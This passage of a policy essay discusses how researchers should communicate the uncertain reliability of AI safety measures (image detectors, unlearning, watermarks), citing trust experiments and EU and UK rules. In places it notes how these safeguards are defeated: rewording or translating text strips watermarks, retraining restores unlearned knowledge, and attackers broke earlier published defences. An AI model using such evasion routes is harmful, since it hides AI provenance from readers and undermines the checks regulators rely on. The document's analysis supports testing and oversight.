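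> Our software correctly sorted 97% of 500 images we chose ourselves, half photographs and half AI-generated. Nobody has yet tried to fool it, and we don't expect it to do as well on scans, screenshots or images from newer generators. If 1% of a platform's pictures came from AI, only about a third of the images the software flagged would be AI-generated (plausible range 17% to 60%), even if its error rates stayed the same. Before a platform relies on the software, another team should try to fool it, and the platform should run it on live uploads and count the errors and staff hours. We will review this advice in six months, and withdraw it sooner if other testers find that the software flags more than one ordinary photograph in twenty.

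If the legislator then asks, "Can this be done?", the team could reply, "Yes, on pictures we chose ourselves, but nobody has shown that it works on a real platform or against people who try to fool it."

A researcher who answers an official's question with "yes" should state the result's limit in the same sentence. An official who repeats the answer may drop a second sentence, as happened when British ministers described their scanning prototypes. If the official insists on a one-word answer, the researcher should find out what she is deciding. "Yes" is fair if she wants to know whether to fund a larger trial, but the answer is "unknown" if she wants to know whether platforms could comply with a requirement next year.

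When researchers describe an unlearning result, they need to choose the verb most carefully. Bogen and colleagues avoid the technical term "exact unlearning" because readers could take it to mean that a method can unlearn anything perfectly. "Removes hazardous knowledge" could mislead readers in the same way. A researcher could instead say, "We can stop a model from answering most of our test questions, but someone who retrains it may get the answers back."

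### Whether stating uncertainty lowers trust

Many researchers fear that an audience will trust them less if they admit doubt. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one of them, participants read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. They then rated their trust on a seven-point scale:

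| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small drop in trust for the range was not statistically significant in this experiment. When van der Bles and colleagues combined all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the sentence by 0.55. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the source.

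They also ran an experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Adding a range to the 3.9% rate ("between 3.7% and 4.1%") did not measurably reduce trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't reduce trust either, but in the online experiments it didn't make people see the number as less certain. So a researcher who describes her detector as "an estimated 97% accurate" has probably told her readers nothing about its limits.

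In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same among 10,519 people in twelve countries. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source, while saying the number was uncertain without giving a range lowered trust in both. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the studies had found no effect.

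These results support the numerical range in the note above. Van der Bles and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that people differ considerably in what they take "likely" to mean, which helps justify the IPCC's fixed scale.

Some people may still react badly to a range, whatever the average reaction. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies in which a range made the source seem honest and competent to between 25% and 49% of participants, and dishonest and incompetent to between 8% and 20%. If people who react badly are on the committee making the decision, the average reaction won't help the researcher much.

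A range describes uncertainty about a number, but a maturity statement such as "nobody has tried to fool it" also expresses doubt about the quality of the evidence. Most of these experiments didn't test that kind of doubt. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* found that people trusted information less, and used it less in their decisions, when they learned that the evidence was of low or uncertain quality. Explaining why the quality was low made no difference.

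That is the strongest experimental evidence against candour, but it partly shows that candour works, because a legislator who learns that nobody has tested a detector against attacks ought to rely on it less. The researcher wants the legislator to trust the result as much as the evidence warrants, and to keep trusting her. She would have more reason to worry if an honest caveat led people to doubt everything else she said.

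How a researcher words a caveat may affect how much people trust her. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025), a review of research on health communication, describes a study in which college students read about cancer research and rated a scientist as more trustworthy when she pointed out her own study's limitations. A repeat of the study in shopping malls found neither a benefit nor a harm for scientists. In another study, people trusted a scientist less after he said that his figure for long COVID was "of limited significance". Gretton and Mastroianni suspect that the caveat was too strong. A researcher can avoid this by saying what her result establishes before she says what it doesn't.

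Open disagreement between experts tends to reduce trust more than one expert's caveats do. This is a particular problem for safety measures, because the people who build a defence and the people who attack it often publish opposite conclusions. They could limit the loss of trust by writing the maturity statement together and noting where they still disagree.

All these experiments tested members of the public, mostly with official statistics or health news. Legislators have advisers, party positions and a vote to cast, so they may react differently.

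### When the cautious researcher loses

People can trust a balanced message more than a persuasive one and still be less persuaded by it. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, compared the two kinds of message. People who read the persuasive message about nuclear power found it less trustworthy, yet they supported nuclear power more strongly than those who read the balanced one. The messages about vaccines produced no such difference in people's intentions. Caution may also reduce the number of people a researcher reaches. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, found that messages about science spread less online when they express uncertainty.

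If two teams appear before a committee and only one says that its detector is untested against attackers, the other may well get the funding. The cautious team's own supporters may also trust it less. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expected caveats to lower trust most among people who already agreed with the evidence (*The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*). But van der Bles and colleagues found that people's views on immigration did not change how they reacted to uncertainty about migration figures, so this second risk is less well established.

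However, the advantage of sounding certain may not last. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, had participants read an announcement about a vaccine's effectiveness and later gave them conflicting information. Trust fell further when the announcement had sounded certain than when it had acknowledged uncertainty. Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, also found that stating uncertainty at the start protected a health authority's reputation when its findings changed. A researcher who presents a new defence should expect somebody to break it, and she will need the committee's trust when that happens.

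Caveats can also give opponents less to attack. A single altered AI image that the detector misses refutes the claim that it "reliably detects AI images", but not a claim limited to unaltered images. Opponents can still quote the team's statement that some tests haven't been run, but the team has already named those tests and can ask for money to run them.

This reasoning is less comforting when the committee votes only once and the confident team faces no consequences for being wrong. Individual researchers can't fix that by being honest. Funders, journals and buyers would have to make overstatement riskier and reduce the disadvantages of caution.

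### Paying people to check

Funders could start by paying for replication. Carlini and colleagues mention in a footnote that Athalye and two colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences from a 2018 conference as attacking them. With working code for every defence, Athalye's team might have tested about six times as many in the same time. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish their code and the exact model they tested.

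Checking a result can take months of work even when the code is public. Kapoor and colleagues describe two editors who tried to reproduce every paper in a special issue of a social science journal. After 13 months and dozens of emails with the papers' authors, they had reproduced 7 of the 12. A funder could reserve part of each grant for another team to repeat the experiment and attack the measure. It could release the final payment only when both teams have published.

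Prizes attract more attackers than a single team can recruit, and Anthropic's public challenge found weaknesses that months of earlier testing had missed. But an unclaimed prize is evidence of robustness only if people tried hard to win it, so the organisers should publish how many people took part, how many hours they spent and what partial successes they had. They should pay for partial successes too, or attackers may keep them secret. It would also help if somebody other than the developer chose the questions and graded the answers.

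Only some early results need an independent tester. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* recommends independent assessment where errors would have severe consequences, where experts contest the assumptions, or where an institution's incentives make its own review hard to believe. A safeguard against biological weapons plainly meets these criteria, but an image detector that only suggests labels might not. The tester needs the right to publish without the developer's approval, a right METR lacked when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

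Failures are the hardest results to obtain. Successes that don't hold up can still become influential, and Kapoor and colleagues point to evidence that researchers cite non-replicable findings more often than replicable ones. Medical researchers partly address this problem by recording each trial in a public register before it starts. If 100 teams registered tests of their safety measures and five later announced perfect results, a legislator could see that 95 others had tried. Journals could also agree to publish a test based on its design, before anyone knows the result. Companies that test privately could ignore both arrangements unless funders and customers refused to count any test not registered in advance.

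## When can a law rest on a measure that is not yet mature?

Legislators may have to vote on a safety measure before anyone has run the tests it still needs, even when the existing evidence has been reported candidly. Besides imposing a full requirement or passing no law, they can write a rule whose requirements increase as methods improve, or one that makes companies collect the missing evidence.

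### Ways to allow for missing evidence

The European Union and the United Kingdom have used several legal devices for this, often in combination:

| Device | Example | What it offers | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility clause | The AI Act's duty to mark AI content "as far as this is technically feasible" | The duty can grow as methods improve | Companies and authorities may disagree about what is feasible |
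| Staged deadline | A later date for making different companies' watermark detectors work together | Engineers have time to agree on a method | They may not have one by the deadline |
| Duty to test and report | Tests of a watermark before launch and regularly afterwards | Evidence that companies might not otherwise collect | Companies may choose easy tests |
| Pilot | A regulatory sandbox, where a company tests a system under official supervision | A failure affects fewer people | The trial may be too small to reveal rare failures |
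| Review date | A review of the Transparency Code at least every two years | Officials have to look at the evidence again | Attackers may need only weeks |
| Power that waits for accreditation | Ofcom's power to make companies scan for illegal content | No company has to install a tool that hasn't met a standard | The standard may be too low or measure the wrong thing |
| Ban on an outcome | The AI Act's ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes | Companies can combine measures and replace weak ones | Authorities have to judge whether the safeguards work |

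The ban on sexual deepfakes, which has applied since 2 December 2026, doesn't prescribe a technique. As the law firm William Fry explains, it covers systems intended to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers general image tools if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The provider can use refusal training, filters, cleaner training data or a combination, as long as these demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, compared with €15 million or 3% for failing to mark AI content.

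This kind of rule doesn't require legislators to predict which measure will work. It suits harms that an authority can recognise when they happen, such as an intimate picture of a real person. It is less useful for dangerous biological knowledge, because an inadequate safeguard might be discovered only after it had contributed to an epidemic.

### What "technically feasible" requires

In guidelines issued in July, the European Commission (2026) interprets the feasibility clause in the AI Act. A solution is technically feasible if providers can build it into the relevant kind of system using existing technology and engineering methods. They don't have to use a solution that nobody has developed or put on the market. The test is objective, so a start-up can't skip an established watermark just because it is short of money.

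The Act also refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The Commission takes this to mean accepted good practice, which doesn't necessarily include research "still in an experimental stage or with insufficient technological maturity". So one successful experiment doesn't mean that every company must use the technique. But providers have to keep adapting their methods, so they could be required to use it once other teams have confirmed the result and other companies have adopted it.

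The Commission also accepts that some solutions may cost too much for the small benefit they bring. For example, a navigation system built into a car may need only metadata if its output can't leave the vehicle, and some technical documents that stay inside a company need no mark. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes that cost alone is not an exemption.

A feasibility clause saves legislators from amending the law each time a watermark improves. Its weakness is that accepted practice depends partly on what companies choose to do. If every large provider used the same fragile text watermark, that watermark might become the standard by which authorities judged them all. Companies would also have some reason not to develop a better one, since doing so would raise the standard they have to meet. The guidelines are not binding, and Medianews' *Od 2 grudnia starsze generatory AI też muszą znakować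 treści* (2026) points out that the Court of Justice of the EU has the final say on interpretation.

### How the Transparency Code treats weak techniques

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* translates the clause into specific commitments and is unusually open about the techniques' limits. It requires both signed metadata and a watermark for most media because no single technique is good enough yet. This requirement is provisional, and a company may later use one technique if it can prove that the technique works at least as well as the combination.

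Two layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose metadata survives reposting half the time and a watermark survives 80% of the time. If the failures are independent, at least one mark survives 90% of the time. The gain is smaller against someone who wants to deceive, because they will probably try to remove both marks. Plain text has no second layer, and watermarks are weakest there.

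The drafters made forensic detection optional because it was "not deemed mature enough" to meet the Act's requirements. A provider may offer it to find content whose marks have been removed, and may limit the results to verified experts. The judgement about maturity is reasonable for video detectors, which did badly on content in circulation, but less fair to the best text detectors, which did much better in recent tests. Companies can still use those text detectors voluntarily.

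The Commission's general rule is that people who see AI content should have a way to check it. It makes a considerable exception for text watermarks, whose detectors may be limited to verified experts, but only until more reliable detectors become the norm.

The experts entitled to access include educational organisations, so a university could obtain a detector and use it to investigate cheating, a use the evidence doesn't support. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a Hungarian news report, predicts that students who hand in a chatbot's work will run a much greater risk. It also warns that the watermark practically disappears if they reword the text a little or translate it into English and back. Anthropic is more optimistic about light editing, but no provider has published detection rates that would show who is right.

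The drafters delayed one requirement because the necessary standards didn't exist. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can adopt a common way to send queries to the right detector, add a public sign to the content showing which detector to use, build a shared detector, or use another solution that works comparably well.

A sign that leads people to the right detector would improve accuracy as well as convenience. Suppose an editor has to run a reader's letter through 20 companies' detectors, and each wrongly flags 1% of human writing. If the errors are independent, a human-written letter has about an 18% chance of at least one false flag. With the sign, she would avoid most of these errors.

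### Providers that mark their own tests

Signatories have to test their marks under realistic conditions, before launch and regularly afterwards. They must check whether the marks survive compression, screenshots, paraphrasing and deliberate attacks, and test the detector on content without their mark. A company that did this in good faith would learn a great deal about how well its marks and detector work.

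But the drafters ask for "low error rates" without giving a number, and each company decides which attacks are plausible enough to test. For now, companies may use their own benchmarks and don't have to involve independent experts. A company could honestly report good results because it had chosen easy texts and weak attacks, as many developers of earlier defences did.

Authorities can partly check this by asking for a company's documentation and for access to its marking and detection tools. The Code also provides for free access to detectors for regulators, independent researchers and journalists, with no limit on the number of requests. A regulator could ask a chatbot for 1,000 long answers, have another AI model reword them, and submit both versions to the provider's detector, which would be enough to estimate each detection rate to within about three percentage points. The regulator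 could repeat the test for every large provider, using the same texts and the same attack, and publish the results.

Official approval of the Code doesn't replace such a test. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the Code adequate on 8 and 9 July 2026. They assessed whether companies could use the Code to demonstrate compliance, and did not certify any company's watermark. The drafters write that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

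By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission's list (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company that signs has to accept every commitment in the section. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply, and the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) warns that they may get more requests for information. This encourages companies to sign, but the number of signatures doesn't show how well the marks work.

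Even with these faults, the Code is a better basis for regulation than a simple order to watermark everything, because it identifies which techniques are weak and makes some of the exceptions temporary. Its main failing is that it requires companies to produce evidence but not to publish it in a form outsiders can compare.

### Since 2 December 2026

Dagens PS's *2 december* (2026), a Swedish news report, lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot among the older systems whose grace period ended on 2 December. Legislators added the extra four months in an amendment that took effect on 27 July, six days before the duty began. A staged deadline gives companies time to prepare, but such a late change may also encourage them to wait for the next one.

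National authorities do most of the enforcement, and they are not equally ready. Medianews reports that Poland's regulator has been able to inspect and fine companies since 28 October. Ireland has divided supervision under the AI Act among 15 authorities. In Sweden, the telecoms regulator's assignment to check the marks ends on 31 December. The regulator will become part of a new agency in January, and Dagens PS found no mention of AI Act supervision in that agency's instructions.

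These differences matter because a feasibility clause leaves so much for the authorities to decide. If one country's regulator tests watermarks against paraphrasing and another's only reads the company's documents, the same product may face different standards. The first reports came out within a day after the deadline, too early to judge whether the rule works.

### A power that waits for approved technology

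The UK took a different approach to scanning private messages. In 2023, a minister promised that Ofcom would wait for feasible technology. Before Ofcom issues a notice under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, it must obtain the skilled person's report, warn the company and consider specified matters.

The Act allows two kinds of notice. Ofcom explains that it can require a company to use accredited technology against terrorist content or child sexual abuse material. For child sexual abuse material, it can instead require the company to make its best efforts to develop or find technology that meets minimum standards of accuracy, so Ofcom doesn't have to wait for a finished tool. The government sets the standards after advice from Ofcom, and Ofcom's *Consultation* says that either Ofcom or someone it appoints will accredit the technology.

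In February 2026 the system was still not operational because the government had not approved any standards, and Ofcom had issued no notices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices* (2026). Ofcom sent the government its advice in May. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom favoured accreditation by audit and rejected mandatory independent testing. The UK government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September, about three years after the minister's promise.

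This removes one obstacle to a notice, but Ofcom would still have to complete the other steps and decide that the notice was necessary and proportionate. The choice of an audit also matters because an auditor can find gaps in a developer's evidence but doesn't usually measure the software's performance again. If the developer tested its software on unrepresentative pictures, a careful auditor might notice but be unable to say how often the software would fail on other people's pictures.

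Inaccuracy is only one objection to scanning. Ofcom would have to weigh the loss of confidentiality separately, and certifying a tool as accurate might make the remaining objections look less important than they are.

A legal power that goes unused until a measure is ready protects people from a premature measure better than a feasibility clause does, because no company has to install anything in the meantime. But abuse that a good tool might have detected continues during the delay, and messaging companies have spent years not knowing whether they will have to redesign their services.

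### Acting before the evidence is complete

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that requiring a very high standard of evidence before regulating leads governments to neglect some risks, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They still value evidence, and propose that governments start with rules that help people identify and study risks, such as duties to document systems and report incidents.

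In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) put more emphasis on basing policy on scientific understanding rather than hype. But they also want policy to produce evidence, for example by encouraging tests before release, making companies disclose more about their safety practices, and protecting outside researchers who examine AI systems in good faith. The two papers therefore agree on much of what governments should do first, and neither supports waiting passively until researchers have finished.

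The comparison with tobacco is less useful for deciding whether to require a particular safety measure. Tobacco companies mainly disputed that smoking was harmful, and few people doubted that smoking less would reduce the harm. With AI, legislators may be convinced that a danger is serious and still not know whether the proposed measure reduces it. For example, strong evidence that AI could help someone make a biological weapon is a reason to act, but doesn't show that unlearning works.

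The case against acting early is strongest when a weak measure makes people less careful. Suppose a law requires platforms to label AI images, and viewers disbelieve every fake that carries a label. They may also start to trust unlabelled images more. If a share d of fakes get a label, and belief in unlabelled fakes rises from b₀ to b₁, viewers end up believing more fakes than before when

$$(1-d)\,b_1>b_0$$

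In one 2025 audit, major platforms labelled a third of fakes. At that rate, if viewers believed 20% of fakes before the rule, it does harm once they believe more than 30% of the unlabelled ones. If platforms label 90%, viewers can't end up believing more fakes than before, even if they believe every unlabelled one.

However, the rule's effect depends on the share of deceptive fakes that platforms label, and the makers of those fakes will try to avoid labels. If platforms label only 5% of them, the rule does harm once belief in the unlabelled ones rises from 20% to just over 21%. The calculation leaves out other effects, such as people wrongly dismissing genuine photographs, but it shows why a legislator shouldn't judge a labelling rule by how many harmless AI pictures carry a label.

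This risk would be smaller if the label said only "made with AI" and publicity explained that a missing label means nothing. However, Hamit (2026) reports in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* that Google, which signed the Code, warned that overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse users.

### What should decide the question

Legislators should first consider how much harm a failure would do. If a watermark disappears from an advertisement, a few people may not learn that AI made the picture. If a detector wrongly reports a family photograph as child abuse, the police may investigate an innocent parent. Legislators can reasonably require watermarks while engineers are still improving them, but they need much stronger evidence before requiring such a detector, including evidence about its mistakes.

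Lawmakers should also ask what people will stop doing because the measure exists. Requiring a misuse classifier is less risky if the company must keep its other safeguards, because if the classifier fails, people are still roughly as protected as they were before. It is much riskier if the company can use the classifier to justify releasing a more dangerous model. The law should say what a measure may not replace, and should forbid officials from treating a detector's negative result as proof that content is genuine.

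A rule that officials can change quickly can rest on weaker evidence. The exemption for short texts shows how to do this. William Fry notes that the length limit appears in the Code and not in the AI Act, so updating it doesn't require new EU legislation. A review every two years is still slow for this field, so a legislature could add events that trigger an earlier review, such as a published attack that removes most marks with little effort.

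But changing the rule may not undo its effects. Suppose a law let companies release a model's weights because unlearning had lowered the model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge. If somebody later recovered that knowledge, legislators could repeal the law, but people would still have their copies of the model. For a decision like that, outside teams need to attack the model before its release.
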